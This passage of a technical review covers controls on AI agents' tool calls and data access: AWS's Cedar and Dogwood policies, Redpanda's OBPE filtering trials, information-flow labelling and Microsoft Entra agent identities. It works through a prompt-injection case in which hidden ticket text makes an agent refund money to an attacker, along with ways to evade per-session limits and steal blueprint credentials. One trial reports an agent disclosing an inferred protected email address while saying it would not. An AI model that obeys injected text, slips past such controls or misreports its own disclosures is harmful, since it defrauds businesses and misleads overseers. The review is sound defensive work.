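Since June 2026, rules can also depend on Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's service for detecting prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive information. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), the service can check both a tool call's input and its output. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* explains that the gateway requests a check, receives confidence scores and uses them in the policy decision, which compares them with a threshold set by the rule's author. Other companies can now supply checks too, and Gibson (2026), in *Check Point announces integration with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, reports that the security company Check Point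 has connected its own.

This could help when the agent fetches the ticket, because a detector might catch the hidden instruction there. It would do little at the refund call, which contains an order number, an amount and an account, none of which looks like an injection.

Cedar applies a guardrail's threshold exactly, but the score is a classifier's estimate, so an attacker who gets past the classifier also gets past the rule. AWS's announcement gives no detection rates. Guardrail conditions therefore seem best used only to refuse calls that other rules would have allowed.

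### Traffic that the gateway doesn't check

An agent can bypass the gateway, just as it can bypass a sidecar, if its own process also holds the refund token. AWS describes the gateway as a checkpoint that the model can't get around, but this is true only if the company has closed the other routes, for instance by keeping the credentials at the gateway and limiting the agent's network access.

Policy applies only to tools. MCP servers can also offer *resources*, such as files, and *prompts*, which are ready-made texts for the model, and the gateway always allows both. A company that restricts a tool for reading customer files should therefore make sure that no server offers the same files as resources.

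Few tests come from outside AWS. Classmethod's engineers tried individual rules, including a refund limit of 200 dollars, and their posts help confirm that the product can do what AWS describes. Their tests don't measure how often attacks succeed, how many legitimate calls a realistic set of rules would block, or how well companies write the rules. AWS's own worked examples mostly list expected results. Neither source provides results comparable to Progent's scores on AgentDojo.

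### Rules that depend on earlier calls

A plain Cedar rule cannot limit what an agent does over a series of calls, such as ten refunds of 450 dollars each. In August 2026 AWS added *temporal policies*, which can depend on what an agent has already done in a session. Companies write them in Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar. The gateway records each call and its outcome, and a Dogwood rule can count earlier calls, add up their amounts, or require that one call came before another.

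AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives a budget rule that forbids transfers once their total within five minutes reaches 3,000 dollars. The total includes the transfer under review, so the gateway allows two transfers of 1,000 dollars and refuses a third. If the shop set the limit at 1,000 dollars over 24 hours, the attacker would get two refunds of 450 dollars in a session, and the gateway would refuse a third because it would bring the total to 1,350 dollars.

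Dogwood can also guard against the wrong account without an interceptor, using a rule that permits a transfer only if an earlier lookup in the session returned the same account. For the shop, the rule should also match the order number. Otherwise an attacker who is also a customer could have the agent look up the attacker's own order, and the rule would then allow the refund for order 4417 to go to the attacker's account.

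The effect of a cap on total transfers depends on whether the rule counts requested or completed transfers. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) retells AWS's example of three 2,000-dollar transfers that arrive before any of them has finished, under a 5,000-dollar cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because the total is still zero at each check. Changing one word so that the rule adds up requests instead makes it refuse the third.

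A more serious problem is that the totals are kept per session. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the caller supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts a new count. AWS therefore warns that a limit of this kind is "not a security control against a determined caller". An injected instruction can't change the identifier if ordinary application code sets it, but an agent that can run its own code might be able to.

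Even if the session identifier is genuine, the shop has to decide what counts as a session. If each ticket is a separate session, an attacker who opens ten tickets can collect a 450-dollar refund from each without exceeding the 1,000-dollar limit in any session. If a session lasts all day, a few legitimate refunds will use up the limit. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) advises companies to keep sessions as narrow as possible, because the gateway can handle only one authorization request at a time per session. Narrow sessions help with speed but make totals less useful.

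The shop needs a total for each customer or destination account across all sessions. An interceptor could keep this total in a database, or the payment service could enforce a limit on it directly. AWS previewed dollar limits in December 2026, but KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reports that these cap spending on Bedrock's models, so they don't limit how much an agent pays out.

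Dogwood rules also lose the automated analysis that makes Cedar attractive, and mistakes in AWS's own August post suggest how much that could matter. The post presents seven controls for a private bank's trading agent. One caps a session's total trades at 60,000 dollars, and another requires approval for any trade over 25,000. AWS writes both as permit rules, and in Cedar and Dogwood a single matching permit is enough to allow an action. If a bank installed the rules as printed, a trade of 24,000 dollars would satisfy the approval rule and go through even after the session had passed its cap. The cap also mistakenly adds up a cost field on price lookups instead of on trades. The budget rule in AWS's documentation avoids the first problem by using *forbid*.

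These errors are in a tutorial, not in the product. But people who work on AgentCore wrote the tutorial, and a company's administrators will probably make similar mistakes.

### Totals of information

Limits on spending are easier to enforce than limits on information, because amounts of money can be added up. In their September 2026 review, Surapani and colleagues name two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization: runtime enforcement and "aggregation bounds", which are limits on what an agent can learn by combining permitted requests. For example, a personal assistant with access to a calendar, location history, email and contacts might infer a relationship that none of these sources reveals alone. They compared ten families of mechanisms and found that each addressed this problem only partly or not at all.

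The review also rated Amazon's Bedrock Agents and found no aggregation bounds in it. Bedrock Agents is an older service whose permissions cover whole operations, so the rating doesn't apply directly to AgentCore Policy. Cedar adds the checks on arguments that Surapani and colleagues found missing in Bedrock Agents, and Dogwood adds some ability to consider the sequence of calls.

Dogwood can also partly limit where information goes. For example, a rule can stop an agent from contacting anyone outside the company once it has read confidential data. But the rule's author has to know in advance which data is confidential. If twenty lookups are harmless individually but sensitive in combination, a rule can cap the number of lookups, but it can't measure what the agent could work out from them.

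## Redpanda's experiment: limiting what tools return to the agent

AWS's gateway can cap an agent's lookups, but the results go straight to the model unless a company adds its own filter. According to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), agent frameworks add MCP tool responses to the model's input word for word, without validation.

Redpanda, a data-infrastructure company, checks the agent's request and also filters the response. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues at Redpanda (2026) describe this method, which they call Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), and test a simplified version. Redpanda announced the full version as a product in August 2026.

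### How a permitted read can do harm

Redpanda's *Agentic AI needs governance it can't ignore* (2026) gives an example that involves no attacker. A company's agent sorts support tickets in Jira, a program for tracking work. The agent needs only one Jira board, but it runs on an employee's credential that gives it access to all fifty. A customer pastes an API key into a ticket, and the agent reads it. When someone asks the agent an innocent question, its answer includes the key.

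A narrower credential would keep the agent out of the other forty-nine boards, but the agent would still see the key, which was in a ticket it had to read. Blocking the whole ticket would protect the key but stop the agent from doing its job. The remaining option is to return the ticket without the key.

Returned text can also contain instructions, like the hidden text in the shop's refund ticket. Once a model has read them, a check on its tools may come too late. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested this with agents that retrieve notes from a long-term memory containing a revoked policy that permitted dangerous actions. When a guardrail refused dangerous shell commands but the old policy stayed in the notes, agents still ran a dangerous tool in 17% of 360 trials. Filtering the policy out of the notes contained the harm.

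### From the agent's request to the filtered response

"Out-of-band" means that the rules and the agent's identity travel through channels that the agent can't reach. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages investments for several clients. When the agent requests a client's holdings, the gateway identifies the client from the agent's credential and adds that client to the request. Because the agent doesn't name the client itself, injected text can't substitute a different one.

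Redpanda goes further in its announcement, claiming that a policy is only a suggestion if the agent can see it. That is fair for rules in a prompt, but a gateway can enforce a rule just as well when the agent knows it. Redpanda's own production system deliberately includes some limits in the tool descriptions it gives the agent.

Suppose a shop employee asks the support agent to summarise delivery complaints, and the agent requests every open ticket. OBPE would handle the request in this order:

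1. **Identity.** The platform attaches the agent's identity to the call, outside the arguments that the model writes. The agent therefore can't pose as another agent with a looser policy.
2. **Translation.** A connector, which is code written for one service, turns the call into typed objects that rules can refer to. Here the action is "list", the resource is the ticket collection, and each ticket is a record with named fields.
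3. **Gate.** OBPE permits, defers or denies the call. A deferred call waits for a decision from outside the agent and becomes a denial if none arrives in time.
4. **Request.** OBPE narrows the query to delivery complaints and limits the number of results. If the call is an update, OBPE can remove values that the agent may not set.
5. **Records.** When the service responds, OBPE discards any ticket that the policy doesn't allow.
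6. **Fields.** It removes fields such as internal notes and customers' phone numbers.
7. **Text.** In the text that remains, it masks anything that matches a pattern, such as the format of an API key. It then cleans up the surrounding response and passes the result to the agent.

OBPE filters records while they are still complete, because a rule may depend on a field that the next step removes.

Much of the work goes into the connector, which needs a description of the fields in each tool's response. Few MCP tools declare these fields. Millstone and colleagues cite a count of 100 popular open-source servers, where only 234 of 1,856 tools declared the structure of their output. For the others, somebody has to write the description and keep it accurate as the tool changes.

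Text masking is the least reliable step, and Millstone and colleagues promise only a best effort. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes a rule in another product that recognises US social security numbers as three, two and four digits separated by hyphens, so it would miss a number typed without them.

OBPE's filtering would probably not stop the 900-dollar refund. The hidden instruction is ordinary English in the ticket's description, which the agent needs to read, and no simple pattern would catch it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on company servers, likewise says that the handling of tool responses reduces injection but doesn't eliminate it. The shop would still need a rule on the refund call. Filtering would limit the other harm an injection could do, since the agent can't leak customer details it never received.

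### The data owner's ceiling

The team responsible for a data source sets the most that any agent may do with it. Each agent can also have its own policy, which can restrict those permissions but never add to them. OBPE uses Cedar, the policy language of AWS's gateway, for both policies. The finance team and a summarising agent can therefore use the same tool with different limits, and the data owner doesn't have to review every agent.

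For the shop's tickets, the two policies might combine like this:

| Part of the request | Owner's policy | Agent's policy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Open tickets | Delivery complaints | Open delivery complaints |
| Maximum number | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Fields | Subject, description, order number | Subject, description, phone number | Subject, description |

The phone number stays hidden even though the agent's policy lists it, because the owner's policy doesn't.

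Let T(S) be the set of exchanges that the owner's policy S allows by itself, where an exchange includes both the action on the service and the data that may come back. Let T(S, A) be the set that S allows in combination with an agent's policy A. Millstone and colleagues prove that

T(S, A) ⊆ T(S)

They also prove that the order of the rules makes no difference. Both results follow from how OBPE combines restrictions. It joins filters with "and", takes the lowest limit and keeps only the fields that appear on every list, so another restriction can't enlarge the result. OBPE has no operation that lets an agent's policy widen access, so unlike Progent, it doesn't need a solver to check for wider access.

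The proof rests on five assumptions:

- The platform sets the agent's identity, and every request and response passes through OBPE.
- OBPE refuses any call that the owner hasn't permitted, and the policies and credentials stay fixed during the comparison.
- The connector applies the agent's filter and the policy's filter together, or refuses the call if it can't. OBPE also enforces the limit on results itself, in case the service ignores it.
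- OBPE leaves a field out of an update only if the omission leaves the stored value unchanged.
- The outside facts behind a decision stay fixed while OBPE makes it, and a deferred call sends nothing to the service.

The theorem covers what the policies allow, not which records a particular query returns. If the shop has 5,000 open tickets, a query under the owner's policy alone might return the first 500. The narrower query returns the first 100 delivery complaints, which may include tickets beyond those 500, but only ones that the owner allows.

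The theorem also offers no protection if the owner sets the ceiling too high. For example, the shop's data team might forget that customers paste passwords into the description field.

### 3,621 trials with simulated services

Millstone and colleagues tested the simplified version with invented records in mock-ups of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to manage IT requests. They wrote 71 tasks based on 35 scenarios and ran each three times in each of 17 combinations of model and protection, for a total of 3,621 trials. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

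In the main comparison, every agent's prompt included six data-handling rules, and half of the trials also used OBPE. The primary security measure was a *trace failure*, which the team counted if it found any of three events in the logs: protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change went through.

A model also judged whether the agent had done the task. A completion counted as *safe-useful* only if the agent did the allowed work with the expected tools, had no trace failure and didn't disclose a protected fact in other words. Counting every trial equally, the results were:

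| Measure | No rules or OBPE | Rules in the prompt | Rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact value in the final answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe-useful completion | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The failure rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2% with OBPE, but most of the failures without it were cases in which protected data reached the model. Prompt rules can do little to prevent this when the data arrives with a permitted result. OBPE exists to remove such data, and the same team wrote the policies and decided what counted as protected, so the zero for these cases mainly confirms that the filter worked as designed.

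The drops in disclosed values, from 3.7% to 0.2%, and in forbidden changes, from 5.5% to zero, are better measures of harm prevented. They are much smaller in absolute terms but still substantial. Exposure to the model also matters, because a later injection can extract a secret already in the conversation, and the text may go to an outside company running the model.

In twenty of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played an adaptive attacker that talked to the agent for up to 15 turns and could reword its request after each reply. With prompt rules alone, 173 of 231 completed runs ended in a trace failure, compared with 2 of 227 with OBPE. The attacker had no information about OBPE's rules and didn't try malformed calls against the connector, so a better-informed attacker might have caused more failures.

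The team also added the protections one layer at a time, using Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Protection | Trials without a trace failure | Task fulfilled | Safe-useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, narrower queries and record filtering | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
| Also removes fields | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| Also masks whole fields and restricts updates | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| Also masks patterns in text | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

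Redpanda's experiment is the best evidence for filtering inside a response. Even with rules on which records an agent may read, over half of the trials failed because permitted records contained protected fields. The 100% result comes from a set of tasks where the secrets had formats that the patterns could match.

Results were much worse when a second model reviewed the agent's answers in place of OBPE. A trace failure occurred in 58.6% of the Sonnet trials, because the reviewer acted only after the agent had read the data and made its changes.

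In 116 trials of the main comparison, the mock service failed to apply the combined query properly, and in 65 of those it returned more records than it should have. A real connector should refuse such a query. The fault shows why the assumptions matter, but excluding all 116 trials barely changed the results.

### Why fulfilment fell while safe completions rose

Fulfilment could fall from 79.1% to 60.9% while safe-useful completions rose because fulfilment includes work that the agent shouldn't have done. Suppose one task asks for a forbidden update to a record, and another asks for a summary of tickets that contain protected notes. Without OBPE, the agent may do both, which counts as two fulfilled tasks and no safe-useful completions. With OBPE, the update fails and the agent writes the summary without receiving the notes, which counts as one fulfilled task and one safe-useful completion.

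The overall figures follow the same pattern. In 100 typical trials with prompt rules alone, the agent fulfilled 79 tasks, but only 22 of those completions were safe-useful. With OBPE, it fulfilled 61, of which 59 were safe-useful.

Millstone and colleagues' main estimate is that OBPE increased safe-useful completions by 21.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.5 to 35.2. This is smaller than the difference in the table because it weights each scenario equally. Most scenarios had one task, but the largest had 12, so it dominates any count of individual trials. With the same weighting, OBPE reduced trace failures by 41.2 points, compared with 57.4 in the raw rates. With GPT-5 as a second judge, the gain in safe-useful completions was 19.1 points.

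Agents also failed at some work that the policies allowed. The policies were meant to deny or defer 12 of the 71 tasks, so agents could fulfill at most 83% of the full set. On the 54 tasks where OBPE was meant to alter the request or response and let the work continue, agents fulfilled 71.7%. Some of those failures would presumably have happened without OBPE, but filtering can also mislead an agent. If the shop's agent receives 100 delivery complaints and doesn't know about the limit, it may report that there are 100 in total. A warning would prevent this mistake, but it could also reveal that hidden data exists.

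The experiment can't show how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work. Only five tasks were supposed to pass through unchanged, and agents fulfilled 90% of those. Such tasks would probably make up a much larger share of a company's everyday traffic.

### Inferring what the agent never saw

In four of the 1,065 trials with full OBPE, the agent's answer contained an exact protected email address that the model had never received. The agent had worked it out from a person's name, which it was allowed to see, and the company's usual email format. In some cases the agent gave the address while explaining that it wouldn't disclose it.

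No filter on tool results can prevent this if the agent can guess the answer from the remaining data. The owner could hide the names too, but many tasks need them. A filter on the agent's final answer might catch the address, but it would make the agent somewhat less useful. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), a model that edited agents' answers reduced the disclosure of inferred relationships, but refusals of ordinary requests rose.

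In another trial, row counts revealed parts of hidden email addresses to the agent. OBPE hid the email field in the response but still let the agent filter by it. The agent searched for addresses containing "@partner" and got two matches, then searched for "yara" and "singh" and got one match each. The logs recorded no trace failure because no exact value had leaked.

Database researchers have known since the 1970s that the answers to enough permitted questions about a hidden field can reveal it. This problem is also a small example of the missing "aggregation bounds" that Surapani and colleagues describe.

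OBPE could refuse the agent's filters on hidden fields while still allowing the owner's rules to use those fields. It could also round the counts, withhold results for very small groups or limit the number of related queries. Millstone and colleagues suggest defences like these but did not test any.

### Tracking where data came from

OBPE controls what data enters the conversation but doesn't track it afterwards. Other systems label data or tools by origin and use the labels to decide what an agent may do next. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey, traces this approach to *information-flow control*, a branch of computer security that dates from the 1970s.

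*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated second model process the contents. Before an important action, ordinary code checks that no untrusted text influenced the choice.

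This works better than OBPE against the refund attack. The isolated model could read the ticket and choose from a fixed list, such as "refund", "replacement" or "delivery date". At worst, the hidden text could cause the wrong choice, a risk the shop would have to accept. It couldn't supply an account number, because the main model would never read that text and would take the account from the order records.

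The FIDES team counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary gpt-4o agent and none against FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark also used to test Progent. But FIDES completed only 52.5% of the banking tasks, against 98.8% for the ordinary agent, partly because many of those tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file. The test left out the fixed lists of answers.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SEAgent, which labels whole tools and agents instead of individual values. SEAgent graphs how information flows between them and checks the graph for forbidden patterns. One rule blocks any path from a tool that returns unchecked outside text to a sensitive tool that changes something.

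SEAgent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.14% to zero, but the team measured false alarms on a different benchmark. In the shop, every legitimate refund request also starts with a customer's ticket, so this rule would block all of them. The shop could label tickets as trusted, which would let the attack through, or have SEAgent ask an employee to approve each refund. SEAgent also allows any action that matches no rule.

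In *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) split the work between a trusted agent and an untrusted one with fewer privileges. The trusted agent handles outside text by reference, much as in FIDES, and the user gets a warning before such text reaches a privileged tool. Across four models, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack succeeding rose from 27.84% to 55.67%. But Kim and colleagues counted every warning as a blocked attack because the user might refuse, so they did not account for approval fatigue.

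Coding agents need the same tracking for their command line, since a shell can read a file with one command and send its contents away with the next. *Flowsh* (2026) therefore labels the shell itself. Once the shell has read both untrusted and confidential data, Flowsh blocks network requests to any server that isn't allowed to receive the confidential data.

Labels don't solve the problem of inference either. Costa and colleagues guarantee only that FIDES stops confidential data from flowing directly to someone who shouldn't have it. If the shop's agent contacts the warehouse only when a confidential note mentions fraud, the warehouse can infer what the note says from being contacted at all. Preventing this would require forbidding almost any visible action after the agent reads something confidential, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive to be practical.

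## Microsoft Entra Agent ID: a directory identity for every agent

Filters and data labels limit what an agent can do once it has access to a service. An identity system acts earlier, when the agent's software requests the token that grants access. Microsoft Entra ID is the identity provider for Microsoft's cloud and office software, and its Entra Agent ID component gives each agent its own account. Entra Agent ID became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026).

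During the preview, just over half of the customer environments examined in Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* had agent identities, and almost half of those had more than 100. Silverfort sells identity security, so its customers may not be typical. In September 2026 Microsoft began automatically moving agents built in Copilot Studio, its agent-building product, to Entra Agent ID, according to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent log of changes to Microsoft's documentation.

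### The trouble with a shared account

An agent without its own account usually uses an employee's login or a service account, which is an account for software. Several programs often share one service account.

Suppose the shop runs three agents on one service account. One issues refunds, one answers delivery questions and one writes the newsletter. The account needs every permission that any of the three needs, so the newsletter agent can also issue refunds. If one of them issues a fraudulent refund, the shop can't tell which from the payment service's log, because all three appear under the same account name. The shop also can't cut off the refund agent without cutting off the others, because they all sign in with the same key.

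An employee's login also hides who acted, and it lets the agent do everything that employee can, including work unrelated to support.

In a July 2026 post, Microsoft describes how an agent's permissions tend to grow. A team gives an agent a read-only role, then wants it to fix the problems it finds. The team grants broader access than the agent needs instead of redesigning the role, and rarely revisits the decision. After an incident, the logs may show which tool the agent called but not who authorized the action.

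### Blueprints, principals, agents and user accounts

Each organisation that uses Entra has its own directory, called a tenant. Entra Agent ID adds four kinds of record to it:

| Record | What it is | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | A template for one kind of agent, which holds the credential and shared settings | "Support agent" |
| Blueprint principal | The blueprint's presence in one tenant, where an administrator can grant permissions | The entry for "Support agent" in the shop's tenant |
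| Agent identity | The account of a single agent, with its own ID and permissions | "Refunds" and "Deliveries" |
| Agent's user account (optional) | A second account for systems that accept only users | A mailbox account for "Deliveries" |

The blueprint and its principal are separate because a software company can publish one blueprint for many customers. Each customer's tenant gets its own principal, and Microsoft explains that the customer can remove the blueprint by deleting that principal. Each agent identity always belongs to one tenant.

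In Microsoft's example, a company makes five agents from a "Sales Assistant Agent" blueprint, for different regions and types of customer. An administrator can act on all five at once to apply a rule, withdraw a permission or switch them off.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent between pages about whether each agent has its own credentials or only the blueprint has them. Compass Security, a security-testing company, tried to add a credential directly to an agent identity and couldn't, so it appears that only the blueprint has credentials.

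Google Cloud, AWS and the identity software company Okta also offer identities for agents. A company can use Entra for agents that run on other platforms, and Microsoft publishes instructions for connecting agents on AWS and Google Cloud.

### From the blueprint's credential to one agent's token

Suppose the shop has registered its payment service in Entra, so that the service accepts Entra's tokens. Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* describes how the software behind "Refunds" would get one:

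1. The software presents the blueprint's credential to Entra and names the agent it wants to act as, here "Refunds".
2. Entra returns an exchange token, which is useful only for obtaining another token.
3. The software sends this token back as proof that it may act as "Refunds", and requests access to the payment service.
4. Entra checks that the exchange token belongs to the blueprint from which "Refunds" was made. It then issues an access token for the payment service in the name of "Refunds".

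This is an example of token exchange, which means trading one token for another that is meant for a different service or carries different rights.

Every agent has exactly one blueprint, so an unrelated blueprint's credential can't obtain a token for "Refunds". But the credential of the "Support agent" blueprint can obtain tokens for both "Refunds" and "Deliveries". If the software behind "Deliveries" holds that credential, an attacker who takes control of it can request a token as "Refunds" and pay money out. Agents that share a blueprint are therefore separate only if their own code can't access the blueprint's credential.

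Microsoft recommends using a managed identity as the credential. Azure, Microsoft's cloud, stores and renews it automatically, so there is no fixed secret for someone to copy from a file.

### Alone, for a user or as a user

The steps above are for an agent acting alone. An agent can also act on behalf of a signed-in user, for example to read an employee's email. The employee first signs in to the agent's application. The token from that sign-in is meant for the application, so the mail service wouldn't accept it. The agent exchanges it for a new token that identifies both the employee and the agent acting for them. According to Microsoft, the agent can't exceed the employee's access.

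Some agents need a user account because they have their own mailbox and take part in team chats. Microsoft's *Agent's user account impersonation protocol* adds another exchange to obtain a token for that account.

The distinction matters for *conditional access*, Microsoft's system of rules for whether Entra issues a token. Entra applies the rules each time it issues or renews one. A rule can, for instance, block agents that Microsoft rates as high-risk. Microsoft bases this rating on signs such as a sudden rise in sign-ins or attempts to reach services the agent doesn't normally use. Microsoft documents which account a rule has to cover in each case:

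| How the agent acts | Whose token it gets | What the rule has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | The agent identity's | The agent identity or its blueprint |
| For a signed-in user | The user's, with the agent recorded as acting | The user |
| Through its own user account | The agent's user account's | The agent's user account |

A rule that blocks every agent identity still lets agents act for signed-in users and through their own user accounts. A rule for all users doesn't cover those accounts either. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* gives three separate rules to block all agent access.

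Conditional access also covers only services that rely on Entra. An agent that uses an API key bypasses it, so conditional access wouldn't have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. Access to other companies' applications needs a further agreement between those applications and the identity provider.

An agent acting for a user can do no more harm than that user could, but it can still be a confused deputy. If an employee who can issue refunds asks the agent to handle the malicious ticket, the hidden text can cause the agent to issue a refund with the employee's permissions.

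### Permissions that don't show on the agent's record

An administrator can grant a permission to one agent, or grant it once on the blueprint principal and let every agent inherit it. An agent inherits a permission only if the blueprint marks it as inheritable and an administrator has granted it on the principal. What an agent can do is therefore:

effective(agent) = direct(agent) ∪ (inheritable(blueprint) ∩ granted(principal))

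The symbol ∩ selects permissions that are in both sets, and ∪ combines two sets.

Suppose the shop's administrator grants the principal permission to read orders and issue refunds, and the blueprint marks both permissions as inheritable. "Refunds" now has the permissions it needs. But "Deliveries" can also issue refunds, although nobody decided that it should, and its own record shows neither permission.

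Microsoft confirms that an agent's inherited permissions appear only in the tokens it receives, not on its record in the administration website or the API. Anyone reviewing the permissions of "Deliveries" therefore has to check its blueprint and principal as well.

The blueprint can also mark every permission for a given service as inheritable. Every agent then automatically receives any permission that an administrator later grants the principal for that service, according to Microsoft's *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints*. Microsoft advises administrators to list inheritable permissions by name instead, starting with the essential ones. The shop could let both agents inherit the permission to read orders, and could grant the refund permission directly to "Refunds".

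### Sponsors, expiry and switching an agent off

Every new blueprint and agent identity must have a *sponsor*, a person or group responsible for the agent's purpose and for deciding whether the company still needs it. An *owner* is optional and handles the technical side, including credentials. Microsoft separates the two so that a business manager can be accountable for an agent without being able to reconfigure it. According to Entra Diff, sponsors can disable an agent, but only an owner or administrator can enable it again.

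If a sponsor leaves the company, Entra can transfer the role to that person's manager so that the agent still has a sponsor. But the person named as sponsor may not know about the agent. In one of its tests, Compass Security met the sponsor requirement by entering the name of an existing user.

An administrator can give an agent temporary access through an *access package*, a bundle of permissions assigned for a limited time. Microsoft notifies the sponsor before the package expires, and the sponsor can renew it or let it lapse. Microsoft is also previewing a policy for inactive agents. It warns the owner after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. An administrator has to turn this policy on, and it doesn't affect active agents that have too many permissions.

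An administrator can disable a single agent, or disable a blueprint and stop every agent made from it. Entra then issues those agents no new tokens, but a token an agent already holds may work until it expires, which was about ten minutes in one of Compass Security's examples. Some services can cut off access sooner.

Microsoft acknowledges that Entra's audit log puts agents in the same categories as other programs and users. To find an agent's actions, investigators have to check a field that marks agents or look up the account's ID.

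For the shop, separate identities would change most of what was wrong with the shared account:

| Question | Shared service account | Separate agent identities |
|---|---|---|
| Can the newsletter agent issue refunds? | Yes | Only if it has that permission |
| Can the shop tell which agent issued a refund? | No | Yes |
| Can the shop stop only the refund agent? | No | Yes |
| Does the 900-dollar refund go through? | Yes | Yes |

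The fraudulent refund still goes through because "Refunds" uses the same token for it as for legitimate refunds. An identity makes an agent's privileges visible and revocable, but somebody still has to choose narrow permissions, and the shop still needs to check each refund.

### Which permissions Compass Security could give an agent

Microsoft does set some limits of its own. It bars agents from many powerful permissions and roles, and even an administrator can't grant them. In June 2026 Compass Security published tests of these limits, based on about two weeks of work:

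| Type of access | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions for programming interfaces | 97 of the 1,041 tried | 944, including six that the testers class as dangerous |
| Roles in the Entra directory | Global Administrator and others | Exchange Administrator, Windows 365 Administrator and others |
| Roles in the Azure cloud | None observed | Owner and others |

The figure of 944 is less alarming than it sounds, because an administrator still has to grant each permission and many are presumably harmless. The six dangerous ones matter more. They all apply to Microsoft Graph, which programs use to read and change data in Entra and Microsoft's office products. One allows changes to other applications, three concern privileged access to groups, and two concern assigning directory roles.

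Some of the six have much the same effect as permissions that Microsoft blocks. For example, Microsoft blocks *Application.ReadWrite.All*, which would let an agent manage every application in the tenant, but allows *Application.ReadUpdate.All*, which lets an agent add a credential to an existing application and then sign in as that application. Microsoft lists the forbidden permissions one by one, so its approach has the weakness that Saltzer and Schroeder saw in lists of prohibitions.

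The limits on directory roles have a similar problem. Microsoft writes that agents can hold only lower-privileged roles, such as reader roles, but its list of permitted roles includes the administrator roles for Exchange, SharePoint and Teams, as well as AI Administrator. Compass Security found that AI Administrator can add credentials to blueprints and recommends treating it as highly privileged, so giving it to an agent seems unwise.

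For Azure, Microsoft advises giving an agent a narrow role on a single resource, such as permission to read one store of keys. Compass Security saw nothing that enforces this advice. An administrator could make an agent the owner of a whole set of cloud resources.

### Who controls the blueprint

Compass Security also ran about 460 tests of who can change agents' records, and 60 of the attempts succeeded. The most important successful changes were to blueprints. A blueprint's owner, an Agent ID Administrator or an AI Administrator could make every change to it that the testers tried, including adding a credential. The two existing roles for managing ordinary applications could not control agents.

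Because the credential is on the blueprint, anyone who obtains it can act as any agent under that blueprint. Agent platforms from other companies can create up to 250 agents per blueprint when they work without a signed-in user, and Microsoft's own platforms have no such cap. The damage from a stolen credential depends on the agents' combined permissions, even if each agent's permissions are narrow. A company can reduce this risk by giving agents with sensitive permissions a separate blueprint.

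The testers demonstrated two attacks. In the first, an attacker who had taken over a blueprint owner's account added a new credential to the blueprint. One of the blueprint's agents had permission to assign directory roles, so the attacker could become Global Administrator and control the whole tenant. The risk arises because a fairly junior employee may own a blueprint whose agents have much more powerful permissions than the employee has.

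In the second attack, an attacker publishes a blueprint and persuades an administrator at another company to approve it, along with the permissions it requests. The attacker keeps the blueprint's credential and can create agents in the victim's tenant that inherit the approved permissions. Compass Security recommends checking an outside blueprint's publisher, purpose and requested permissions before approving it.

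The tests did not cover conditional access, which might have blocked some of these steps. A rule that applies to a whole blueprint also covers agents created later, so it would be more useful here than a rule that lists individual agents.

Microsoft had already fixed a related flaw. In February 2026, Silverfort found that someone with the Agent ID Administrator role could take over the accounts of programs that weren't agents, including very powerful accounts. Agent identities are a special type of the accounts that Entra uses for programs, and Silverfort suspects that the permission check didn't properly distinguish them from the other types. Microsoft finished rolling out the fix on 9 April.

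Microsoft's response to Compass Security's findings is less clear. It added Security Reader to its list of permitted roles after the testers noticed that agents could hold the role even though it wasn't listed. Microsoft's May 2026 list of blocked permissions contained none of the six, and the company doesn't appear to have replied publicly about them. It has since changed its documentation to say that agents can hold custom roles, which it previously ruled out. A company can define a custom role that is narrower than any of Microsoft's, but it could also define one that is too broad.

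### Narrow permissions that combine

Permissions that look harmless one at a time can be risky in combination, as can permitted requests for information. Microsoft warns that an agent with access to email, files, tickets and code can take actions that nobody approved as a whole.

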